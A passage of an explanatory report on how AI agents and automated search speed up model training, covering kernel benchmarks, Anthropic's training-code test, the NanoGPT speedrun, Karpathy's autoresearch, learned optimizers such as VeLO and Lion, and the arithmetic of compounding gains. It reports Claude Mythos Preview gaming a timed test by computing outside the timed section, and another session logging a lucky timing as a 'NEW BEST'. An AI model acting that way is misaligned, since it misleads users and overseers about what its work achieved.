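A forward kernel can be useful in training if it also stores the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Its effect is limited because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If a training step spends 20% of its time waiting for communication and 80% on computation, and a third of the computation time goes to the forward pass, making the whole forward pass 4.4 times as fast would shorten the step by about 21%. If the new kernels only matched expert-written kernels already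 in use, they would save no time.

In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels increased peak memory use. During training, much of a chip's memory holds intermediate results for the backward pass. A kernel that needs more memory could force engineers to use smaller batches or recompute more of those results, which could take more time than the kernel saves.

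Communication is even harder to judge from a test on one chip. A kernel that uses every part of the chip may look best when tested alone but slow down the transfers that should run at the same time, as happened with Beam's normalisation kernel. Li and colleagues include some tasks that run on several GPUs. They time these tasks by the slowest GPU and inspect the traffic between GPUs to confirm that the required communication takes place.

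The benchmark also includes a calculation from Muon, an optimizer used to train language models. The direct method updates a large rectangular matrix five times. The experts' faster design does most of the computation on a smaller square matrix, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but lets rounding errors build up. The experts therefore rebuild the square matrix from the large one partway through. An agent that found the faster method but left out this correction might pass a short test and still make training less accurate.

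## Experiments in which agents speed up a whole training run

A kernel benchmark can't show whether a training run gets shorter, so some experiments measure the whole run. An agent receives the code that trains a complete model, usually a small one, and tries to reduce the time or compute that training takes. It can rewrite kernels, and it may also be allowed to change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the model's design.

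### Anthropic's training-code test

For about a year, Anthropic gave its leading new Claude models the same task. Each model received code that trains a small language model using only a CPU, and had to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrote the code, ran it, timed it and tried again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.99 times as fast on average, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 made it 1.88 times as fast, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models (the report on capabilities and risks that accompanies a new model). For later models, Anthropic reports averages of 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5, 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.9 times for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

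That human figure is for roughly one day's work. An expert with several weeks might get much further, so the test shows that Claude is much quicker than a person, but not that people couldn't reach a 52-fold speedup.

Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Suppose the fastest possible version of a program takes one minute. An agent that finds it scores 52 if the starting code takes 52 minutes, but only 2 if an engineer has already cut the time to two minutes. Comparisons between models are safer, since the models all start from the same code.

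Averaging speedups can also exaggerate the gain. Two attempts with speedups of 4 and 100 average 52, but their average running time is 13% of the original, a speedup of only 7.7. Results also depend on the software around the model. On a kernel task from the same set of tests, Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 190 with Anthropic's standard agent software and 427 with an experimental version.

Mythos Preview also found a way to cheat on the training task. It moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only looked up the answer. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores, and people checked the best-scoring attempts by hand.

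The test has since lost most of its usefulness. In June 2026, Anthropic still ran its automated research tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and described the results as on trend. But it no longer relied on them to judge risk, because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of the tasks. Anthropic didn't run the tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public training contest. It did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR adds that Anthropic may have trained its models specifically for tasks of this kind, in which case the result would overstate their general ability to speed up training.

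### The NanoGPT speedrun

Competitors in the speedrun try to train a language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The model is a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and its loss on held-out web text has to reach 3.28. Each record comes with its training script, so the next competitor can build on it.

People cut the training time from the equivalent of 45 minutes for the starting version to a record of 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. The final script was about 19 times as fast as the first.

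Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could repeat this progress. They turned 19 of the records into tasks. In each, the agent starts from the script that held the record at the time and tries to match the improvement that people made next. The score is

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

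If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered 50% of the speedup.

The agents used four models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average without hints. With pseudocode describing the change, o3-mini recovered about 40%. It reached its best result, 46%, when it also had a description in words and a short paper on the method. But two of the models did slightly worse when the researchers added an explanation of FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that one record used and that those models may not have seen in training.

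In a part of the experiment more relevant to compounding, Zhao and colleagues had their best agent build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human record, it recovered 60%. The agent's earlier changes had apparently made its code harder to improve, so its success on separate tasks was a poor guide to how much speedup it could accumulate.

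Agents improved greatly within a year. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, competed on the speedrun's optimizer track. That track counts training steps instead of time, and competitors may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. Both agents beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 set the record at 2,930.

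This is a saving of 2%, and the search used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours. The saving would pay for the search only if it carried over to training runs that total more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The first phase of Beam's training was more than four times that size, so even a gain this small could be worth finding if it works on large models. (Prime Intellect ran the search on idle GPUs, which made it cheaper.)

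METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes comparing agents with people by budget, because comparing only their best results ignores cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which it and human engineers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the engineers on budgets below that amount and less on budgets above it. An agent could therefore be the best choice for a quick first round of tuning, even if experts eventually find more improvements.

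The speedrun's history provides another comparison by showing what agents add after years of human work. METR classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 by how deep each change was and where the idea came from, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. METR (2026) argues that such a history is especially useful when the task resembles real AI research, as training a language model does.

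### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that lets a coding agent work on the training script of a small language model. The script has about 630 lines, runs on one GPU, and is a shortened version of the one in nanochat, his open-source project for training such models.

The agent changes the script, trains a model for exactly five minutes, and measures the validation loss, the loss on text the model hasn't trained on. If the loss is lower than before, the agent saves the change and continues from there. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, points out that the loss is measured per byte of text, so the agent can change the model's vocabulary without distorting the comparison.

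Because training time is fixed at five minutes, a change can succeed by making each step faster or by making the model learn more from each step. The best script for one GPU may not be the best for another, since a faster GPU fits more steps into the same time.

In an early run, the agent made 110 changes in 12 hours and lowered the validation loss from 0.862415 to 0.858039, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* (2026). That is a 0.5% reduction with no increase in training time. In a later run of about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together also improved a larger version of nanochat, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Nanochat's time to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to press coverage cited by Verdent.

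This 11% saving is more informative about real training than Anthropic's 52-fold speedup, because a person had already put work into the starting code. Karpathy said it had seemed to him "already a fairly manually well-tuned project", according to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*. However, it was one person's project, not the work of a large team with specialists for every kernel.

Other people have since used the same method. *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch* claims a 64% improvement after 22 experiments in one night. A gain that large after so few experiments probably means that the starting settings were a poor fit for the writer's machine or data. The result shows that the program works elsewhere, but it doesn't confirm the 11% figure.

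### One accepted change, from diagnosis to gain

HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, used a loop modelled on autoresearch to speed up inference. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes one of the agent's changes step by step. Claude Code was working on a decoder, the program that turns a video model's output into frames.

1. Standard methods, such as shorter numbers and PyTorch's compiler, cut the decoding time from 14.47 to 6.64 seconds. The agent then got stuck and tried one compiler setting after another, each of which changed the time by a fraction of a percent.
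2. Its measurements already showed the cause. Bookkeeping on the CPU kept breaking the program into fragments, so the compiler had no large pieces to fuse.
3. Somov's team added a rule. Any gain below 1% would count as noise, and after two such gains the agent had to make a structural change aimed at the largest measured cost.
4. A few experiments later, the agent rewrote the decoder's caching so that the compiler could handle a whole block at once. The time fell to 4.82 seconds.
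5. A test that the agent couldn't edit compared the new video with the original. The new version passed and was faster, so the loop kept it.

After some smaller changes, the decoder ran in 4.79 seconds, about three times as fast as at the start. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's work, measured 4.758 seconds and found no tricks in the code.

The decisive change came only after people had rewritten the rules, although Somov's title says that no human was in the loop. HeyGen's engineers had already reached the same speedup in 105 experiments that they steered by hand. The agent needed 18 experiments and had no access to their solution. It mainly saved labour, since the company already knew how fast the decoder could be.

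### An agent that changes a network during training

In autoresearch, the agent changes the script between runs. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (6 November 2026) describes an agent that intervenes during a training run. The agent reads the network's internal state, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and changes the training data, the objective (the quantity that training optimizes), the update rule or the architecture.

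To change the architecture, the agent writes a short program and inserts it as a new layer, which doubleAI calls a code layer. Ordinary training then adjusts how much the network relies on it. The agent decides where a code layer might help by using a measure that doubleAI calls the phantom gradient, which indicates what the network needs but can't yet provide. The agent found this measure itself while working on nanochat. In another experiment, layers added during training behaved differently from the same layers added at the start, so the timing of a change also matters.

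The main results concern accuracy, not training time. One network trained on CLRS-Text, a set of problems that standard algorithms can solve. It handled the problem sizes it had trained on but often failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised its accuracy at those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. If the goal is accuracy at those sizes, the agent therefore saved more than half of the training, not counting the agent's own computing.

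Standard algorithms are a favourable case because a short program can solve the problem exactly. doubleAI acknowledges that code can't replace the countless statistical patterns a network learns from large amounts of data, and learning those patterns accounts for most of the cost of training a language model.

The last experiment comes closest to the strict case of a self-applied gain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large model with published weights, acted as the agent and worked on itself. It added a layer of code that reads the model's internal state, and its accuracy on two mathematics contests, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, rose from 64% to 71%. These contests have only a few dozen problems, so the gain amounts to a few more correct answers unless doubleAI averaged over many attempts. The model was also already trained, so the experiment can't show that it would train faster. To show that, doubleAI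 would have to train two copies to the same accuracy, one with the agent and one without, and compare the total compute used, including the agent's.

doubleAI calls these results early signs. They come from the company's own blog post, and no outside group seems to have repeated them yet.

### How much could be luck

Two training runs with the same code usually end with slightly different losses, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are partly random. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will therefore sometimes keep a change that does nothing.

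The number of such mistakes is easy to estimate. Suppose every change is useless and the results differ only by chance. The second run then has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third run has a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier ones, and so on. After n useless changes, the expected number of new bests is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

At this rate, about 6 of 700 changes would be kept by luck. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result, although some of the 20 may still be worthless. His second measurement is stronger evidence. Together, the 20 changes made a new run of a larger model 11% shorter, and a change that had improved a five-minute run only by luck would not have helped there.

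The 2% gain on the speedrun's optimizer track calls for more caution, because it is the best of about 10,000 runs. Confirming it requires rerunning the winning script and the human baseline several times with fresh random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run) and comparing the averages. Somov recommends fixing the seed during a search, which removes some of the variation. But a training change may still happen to suit that one seed, so the final comparison should use several.

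Agents sometimes make this problem worse. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a session in which a user asked the model to make a program faster. After the real gains had run out, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky 7.473 as a "NEW BEST". Anyone who saw only the best time would think the model had found a 1.4% improvement, which is larger than the saving AlphaEvolve made in Gemini's training.

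### Do the gains survive at larger scale?

Some changes found on small models clearly work on larger ones too. The best example is the Muon optimizer, which people invented for the NanoGPT speedrun. Zhao and colleagues cite later work in which Muon also helped train much larger language models. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over across a smaller increase in scale, from one size of nanochat to the next.

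Some gains may grow with model size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites research on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, in which new methods saved a larger share of computing as models got bigger. If that holds for the methods that agents find, an experiment on a small model could underestimate how much computing they would save on a larger one.

There are also good reasons for doubt. A reader's comment under *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compares the speedrun to a hobbyist growing *E. coli*, whose work is unlikely to advance the field much. Anthropic tested Claude agents on a different kind of task, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model can do when trained on correct answers, compared with 23% for two human researchers. However,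 the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Small experiments leave out much of what makes large runs slow. Anthropic's test uses no GPU, autoresearch uses one, and the speedrun uses eight in a single machine. None involves communication across thousands of chips or recovery from hardware failures, which took up a large part of Beam's training time. A five-minute run also favours changes that help early in training, and some of these may have no effect, or do harm, several weeks into a long one.

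Whether a speedup carries over to larger models probably depends most on the kind of change. A better learning rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one, and a kernel tuned for small matrices may be slow on big ones. A new algorithm such as Muon is more likely to carry over, because its advantage doesn't depend on one particular setting. By this reasoning, if an agent mainly adjusts settings, developers will have to find its gains again at each new scale.

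Finding them again at full scale is slow. Karpathy's agent could test 700 changes in two days because each test took five minutes. A developer whose runs last as long as the first phase of Beam's gets one complete result every three weeks. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 makes a similar point about AI research in general. The model is strongest where it gets frequent, objective feedback, but feedback in much real research is rarer and more expensive. Researchers then have to predict which small results will hold up, and METR judges that Mythos 5.1 is still below expert level at this.

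### How much was new to experts

In the speedrun benchmark, agents only have to reproduce what people have already done. Zhao and colleagues warn that models may have seen many of the records in training, so a high score by a newer model might reflect memory more than skill. The poor results of 2025 are harder to dismiss, because the agents failed even though they may have seen the solutions in training.

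Prime Intellect's record is better evidence of something new, since no human competitor had reached 2,930 steps. But the agents started from optimizers, schedules and other methods that people had already published in a public contest, and a new record can come from combining known methods better. This affects how long such gains can continue, though not the length of the training run itself, because combinations of existing methods will eventually run out unless a person or an agent invents new ones.

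### Why 52 times and 1% don't contradict each other

Mythos Preview made a small training script 52 times as fast, while AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The difference is weak evidence of which system is better at speeding up training, because the possible speedup differed greatly between the two tasks.

The speedups differ mainly because the starting code differed. If the arithmetic stays the same, a 52-fold speedup is possible only when the starting code uses less than 2% of the processor's peak, whereas Beam's run could have become at most 4.8 times faster. Anthropic's script must therefore have been very inefficient or have done a lot of unnecessary work. Google's specialists had already removed most such waste from the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved.

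The second reason is that Mythos Preview could change more. It could rewrite the training code as long as the new code passed the checks, while AlphaEvolve could change only the block sizes in one kernel, which limited the possible saving to about 5%.

The other experiments fit this explanation. Karpathy's agent could change a whole training script, but he had already tuned it, and the agent saved 11%. On the optimizer track, agents could change only part of a script that many people had worked on, and they saved 2%. An agent with access to all of Gemini's training code might well save more than 1%, but it couldn't get close to a 52-fold speedup without finding a way to train the model with far less arithmetic.

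A small percentage saving on a large training run can be worth more than a large speedup of a short script. Making a one-hour script 52 times as fast saves 59 minutes on one machine. Cutting the first phase of Beam's training by 1% would free 6,144 GPUs for about five hours.

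## Optimizers and schedules found by search or learned from data

Prime Intellect's agents searched for better optimizers and schedules on the NanoGPT speedrun. Researchers had been automating this kind of search for years before language models could take part.

An optimizer applies one rule to every weight at every step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × direction

In plain gradient descent, the direction is the gradient. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.498. Each batch gives a noisy gradient, so most optimizers use momentum, a running average of recent gradients. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, also divides the momentum by the typical size of the gradient:

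direction = m/√v + λw

Here m is the momentum, v is a running average of the squared gradients, and λw is weight decay, which pulls each weight w slightly towards zero. The full formula adds a tiny constant to √v to avoid division by zero. Dividing by √v makes weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

The learning rate usually starts low. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, this is because AdamW's running averages are inaccurate at first and large models can be numerically unstable early in training.

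There are three main ways to automate the choice of optimizer and schedule. A search program can look for a better formula for the direction of each weight update, a small neural network can replace the formula, or a program can adjust the learning rate while the model trains. The neural networks come closest to literal self-improvement, because some of them have trained themselves.

### Learned optimizers that train learned optimizers

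A learned optimizer is a neural network that takes in information about a weight, such as its gradient and momentum, and outputs how much to change it. The same small network updates every weight, so it can train models of any size.

The optimizer's own weights also need training, which takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a small model, such as an image classifier, for hundreds or thousands of steps. The outer loop changes the optimizer so that the next classifier ends up with a lower loss. To find a useful change, the outer loop adds small random numbers to the optimizer's weights in one copy and subtracts the same numbers in another. Each copy trains a classifier, and the difference between their losses shows which direction is better. Averaging many such pairs gives a gradient for the optimizer's weights.

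Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, then normally uses that gradient to update the learned optimizer's weights, but a learned optimizer can also do this.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues at Google used a learned optimizer to train new ones from random starting weights. They had first trained it on about 6,000 small tasks using Adam, a hand-designed optimizer. For the first 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers improved about as quickly as those trained with Adam. After that they got worse, probably because the first optimizer had been trained only on runs of that length.

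Four months later, the same group removed Adam from the process. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) started with ten optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system picked two of the ten and scored them on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one and the optimizer training it. Half the time, it also tried a different trainer from the group.

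At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, with losses growing out of control. After some days they matched Adam with one fixed learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster because better optimizers were doing the training. They eventually beat Adam even when the researchers tuned its learning rate separately for each task.

These gains compounded, since each one made the next quicker. But the optimizers started from random weights, so much of the acceleration was recovery from a very poor start. Metz and colleagues don't compare the loop with the same ten optimizers trained by Adam, so the experiment can't show that self-training was faster. The run also used a lot of compute, 120 million core-hours over ten days on 500,000 processor cores. The final scores come from the kinds of task the optimizers had trained on.

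The published run ended after ten days, so it doesn't show whether the acceleration would have continued. One reason to expect it to level off is that a better outer optimizer reduces the number of outer-gradient estimates needed without much reducing the compute each one takes. Each estimate took 200 to 800 steps of inner training.

### VeLO and the limits of scale

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a far larger learned optimizer, again with a hand-designed method in the outer loop. One network in VeLO processes each block of weights as a whole, using inputs that include how much of the run is over and how the loss is changing. It then generates a tiny second network that updates the individual weights in that block. Training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

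On 83 small test tasks, VeLO always needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of the tasks it was more than four times as fast. It also beat a close relative of Adam, tuned with 1,000 settings per task, on over 85% of the tasks.

VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than roughly 500 million weights, and its results became unreliable in runs of more than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than untuned Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer, even with batches four times as large. It also needed about twice as much memory as Adam.

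VeLO couldn't retrain itself either. When Metz and colleagues used it to train a new copy of its own design, the loss fell, then diverged after about 500 updates. VeLO did train an older, simpler learned optimizer for three days. That optimizer matched Adam with a tuned learning rate on more than half of the tasks but did not improve beyond that. The researchers concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

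The loop was therefore less stable with VeLO than it had been in 2021, even though VeLO was a bigger and better optimizer. VeLO's training tasks had included some small learned optimizers, but training one of its own size was still too different from those tasks. The 2021 system could also drop a failing optimizer every few hours, while VeLO had to handle the whole training run alone.

### Was VeLO worth 4,000 TPU-months?

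The compute used to find or learn an optimizer is justified only if many later runs use the result. If VeLO shortened training by 10%, people would have to use it in runs that would otherwise take 40,000 TPU-months in total to save as much compute as was used to train it.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* on four larger tasks: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying images and predicting the properties of molecules. They measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target and combined the results into a score. An optimizer that was fastest on every task would score 1. For targets on the training data, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19.

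Part of the reason is that VeLO's steps take longer. In Rezk and colleagues' published timings, a VeLO step took about 39% longer than a step with a conventional optimizer on the ad-click task, about 17% longer on image classification, and almost the same time on the other two tasks. The original speedups were measured in steps, so they didn't include this extra time.

VeLO also turned out to need tuning. The user has to specify in advance how many steps the run will last, and this number affected which targets VeLO reached. With the full number of steps, it reached the training target for molecules but not the one for ad clicks. With 75% of that number, it reached the target for ad clicks but not the one for molecules.

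However, VeLO had the best score on data held back from training, 0.71 against 0.49 for the next-best optimizer and 0.24 for Adam. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO did well because it fitted the training data less closely, an effect similar to stopping the run early. They may be right, but users usually want good performance on new data, so a method that improves it by accident is still useful. The baselines used default settings, so tuning them might have closed the gap.

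None of the four tasks involved training a language model. *PyLO* (2025), which describes a software library for learned optimizers, reports that VeLO reached a lower final loss than Adam on a language model with 355 million weights. This fits the original finding that VeLO's problems start at around 500 million weights.

Newer learned optimizers take much less compute to train. *Celo2* (2026) reports better results than VeLO on models of up to 1.3 billion weights, with an optimizer that needed orders of magnitude less training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) trains its optimizers on only four tiny image-classification tasks, with a hand-designed optimizer as the expert they learn from. The best version beat well-tuned AdamW on every larger task and roughly matched Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. Muon was also the expert that worked best for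 training this version.

### Lion, a rule found by search

An advantage of searching over formulas is that people can read the result. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a short program and used an evolutionary search at Google, with no language model, to change it. The search could insert, delete or alter a line, choosing from 45 mathematical functions. It repeatedly picked two programs from a population of 1,000, copied the better one, made a random change to the copy and removed the oldest program.

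Each test trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip. The search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs per experiment but had to test only a tenth of them, because most were equivalent to earlier ones. All the searches together took about 3,000 TPU-days, or around 100 TPU-months. This is a fortieth of the TPU time VeLO used, though these searches ran on older chips.

When Chen and colleagues allowed changes only to AdamW's constants, the result was clearly worse than that of the full search, even with four times the compute. For mathematical programs, by contrast, Pelleriti and colleagues found that tuning the constants often did as well as the whole search.

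Overfitting was a serious problem. Many programs kept improving on the small test tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times as large, with a bigger model and longer training. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and dropped those that failed to beat AdamW. They then simplified the winner by hand, removing several functions that made no difference. The result, Lion, has three lines. *Grams* (2024), a paper on a later optimizer, uses nearly the same notation, without the weight decay λw:

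u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

new w = w − η(u + λw)

new m = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ are normally 0.9 and 0.99. The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If the momentum is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.10, then 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.008, which is positive, so u is 1 and the weight falls by η (ignoring weight decay). It would fall by the same amount if the sum were 0.8. The momentum becomes 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0188.

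Lion stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. This saves enough memory that one image model needed 8 TPUs instead of at least 16. Lion's training steps were also usually 2 to 15% faster.

The largest reported savings were in image models. Lion matched AdamW's accuracy in classification with as little as a fifth of the computing, and it cut the steps needed to train an image generator by a factor of 2.3. It trained language models 1.5 to 2 times as fast on two small text datasets. Chen and colleagues also trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a much larger dataset. Those trained with Lion predicted text as well as those trained with Adafactor and did slightly better on average on language tasks.

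Google put Lion into production to train the model that predicts which search ads people will click. Like Meta's kernels, this is an example of the broad case.

A more recent search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced a rule based on signs, combined with parts of Adam. The paper presents this as evidence that signs are effective, but its test runs lasted only 500 steps. Short tests may favour this kind of rule in both searches without showing that it is better in a long run.

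### What remains after careful tuning

A new optimizer can look good because the one it is compared with is poorly tuned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million weights. Researchers had claimed twofold speedups for several new optimizers over baselines of this kind.

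Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including Lion, on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For models of up to about 0.5 billion weights, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until further changes stopped helping, then extrapolated from those results to the largest model. Copying settings from one optimizer to another would have been unfair because the best values differ. For example, Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

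With good settings, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Lion and the other optimizers that treat each weight separately had an average speedup below 1.2 times. Muon and other optimizers that process a whole matrix of weights at once did better, but their speedup fell from 1.3–1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion weights.

Even the 1.1-fold speedup may overstate the time saved, because it means that the run needs 9% fewer training tokens, not that it takes 9% less time. If the matrix calculations make each step 10% longer, which Wen and colleagues give as the upper limit for a good implementation, the run saves no time.

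These results agree with Lion's own test on the large text dataset but are harder to reconcile with Lion's speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on smaller datasets. Chen and colleagues say they tuned every optimizer, so a weak baseline may not fully explain the difference. The datasets and batch sizes also differed, and Lion's advantage over AdamW grows with the batch size.

The best optimizer can depend on batch size. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two improved versions of Adam beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because that paper's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own experiments used at least 400,000. Large training runs use batches of millions of tokens, so the larger-batch comparison is more relevant to them.

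The newest learned optimizers have not yet passed a test of this kind. The largest model in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 10 billion tokens, or about 8 tokens per weight. Wen and colleagues used 20 to 160 tokens per weight and found that the best optimizer changed as this ratio rose. If an optimizer beats AdamW in a short run, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would do so in a long one.

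### Schedules that change during training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced an early way to automate the schedule by training several copies of a model at once. The ten self-training optimizers of 2021 also used this method. For example, ten copies might start with different learning rates. Every few thousand steps, the method replaces the weights and learning rate of a poorly performing copy with those of a better one, then changes the rate slightly at random. The series of learning rates that produced the best final copy is a schedule that nobody set in advance.

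The search takes no longer than one training run, but it uses ten times as many chips. For a run like the first phase of Beam's training, the search would need more than 61,000 GPUs.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that the method also favours settings that help now, even if they hurt later. Lowering the learning rate often reduces the loss at once, so a copy that does this early may score best and pass its settings to the others. Good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of the run and accept a higher loss in the meantime.

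Another approach trains a small neural network to choose the learning rate for an ordinary optimizer. A 2020 paper by Metz and colleagues describes several such controllers, including one from 2017 that takes the current loss and outputs the next rate. A controller can do less than a full learned optimizer, but it is easier to train and tends to work better on new tasks. VeLO learned its own schedule without having one programmed in, increasing its step size at the start of a run and reducing it near the end.

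The September 2026 paper *SOLAR*, which shares its name with the tool for calculating hardware limits, applies the idea to language models. It proposes a scheduler that sets the learning rate during pretraining based on the state of the run.

A language model could do the same job by reading the logs and choosing the next learning rate. Prime Intellect's agents did part of this for a model with 124 million weights, but made their changes between runs. doubleAI's agent can change the update rule during a run, although its main results came from added layers of code. GPT‑5.6 Sol intervened when the training of its small draft model became unstable, possibly by changing the learning rate.

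Doing this in a large run is difficult because the loss so far can be misleading. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through may end with the higher one. An agent that reacts to the current loss could fail in the same way as population based training.

*ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) describes a hand-designed method from Meta that needs neither a schedule nor a chosen learning rate. Defazio reports that it beats the best schedules by 31% in very long runs, with 1,000 tokens per weight. If that holds up at larger scale, automatic schedulers will have much less room to improve training.

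Large language models with public training recipes mostly use optimizers and schedules that people designed. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Google DeepMind's Chinchilla used AdamW, and Google's PaLM used Adafactor with a learning rate that was constant at first and then fell according to a fixed formula. Wen and colleagues name the Chinese model Kimi K2 as the notable exception to AdamW's dominance, but it uses a variant of Muon, which people also invented. Other developers may be using optimizers or schedules found by AI systems without saying so.

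## When gains compound: the arithmetic and the economic models

AI systems have cut Gemini's training time by 1% and nanochat's by 11%. Gains of this size would matter much more if each one led to others. Developers often say their gains "compound", but they use the word for three different things, only two of which involve feedback.

### Three meanings of compounding

Separate gains multiply. If one change cuts training time by 1% and an unrelated change cuts it by another 1%, the run takes 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the original time. Ten such cuts leave 90.4%, and making training three times as fast takes about 109 of them. This involves no feedback, since the result would be the same if ten teams had made the ten cuts without knowing about each other.

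When a gain makes training more efficient, the developer can also use the chips, money or working hours saved to search for the next improvement.

Finally, a gain can make the next model better at finding gains. If faster kernels let Google train a stronger Gemini on the same budget, AlphaEvolve can run on that model and may find improvements that the old one missed. Both this and reinvestment are forms of feedback, because the first gain causes part of the next.

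### How far one gain can go

Suppose an agent cuts training time by 1%, this gain leads to another that is k times as large, and so on. With k = 0.5, the cuts are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. Successive cuts multiply, but logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Taking each gain as ln(old time / new time), the whole chain adds up to

total = first gain / (1 − k)

for any k below 1. From a first gain of 1%, k = 0.5 gives a total saving of about 2%, and k = 0.9 gives about 10%. Even with k = 0.9, it takes ten rounds to get two thirds of the way to that total.

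At k = 1 the gains never shrink, so the total speedup has no limit, but tripling the speed takes 109 rounds. At k = 1.1 it takes about 26, which is six and a half years at three months per round, or less than a month at one day per round.

Engineers also keep making improvements that don't depend on earlier ones. If these add 1% every round and k = 0.5, progress rises to 2% per round and stays there. Feedback therefore raises the pace of progress by a fixed factor when k is below 1 and keeps raising it when k is above 1.

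None of the developers has published a value of k for its training system. In the speedrun experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the agent that built on its own code recovered less of each successive speedup. This suggests a low k, but the human speedups the agent had to match were different sizes, so the results can't be converted into a value of k.

### What a 1% saving buys

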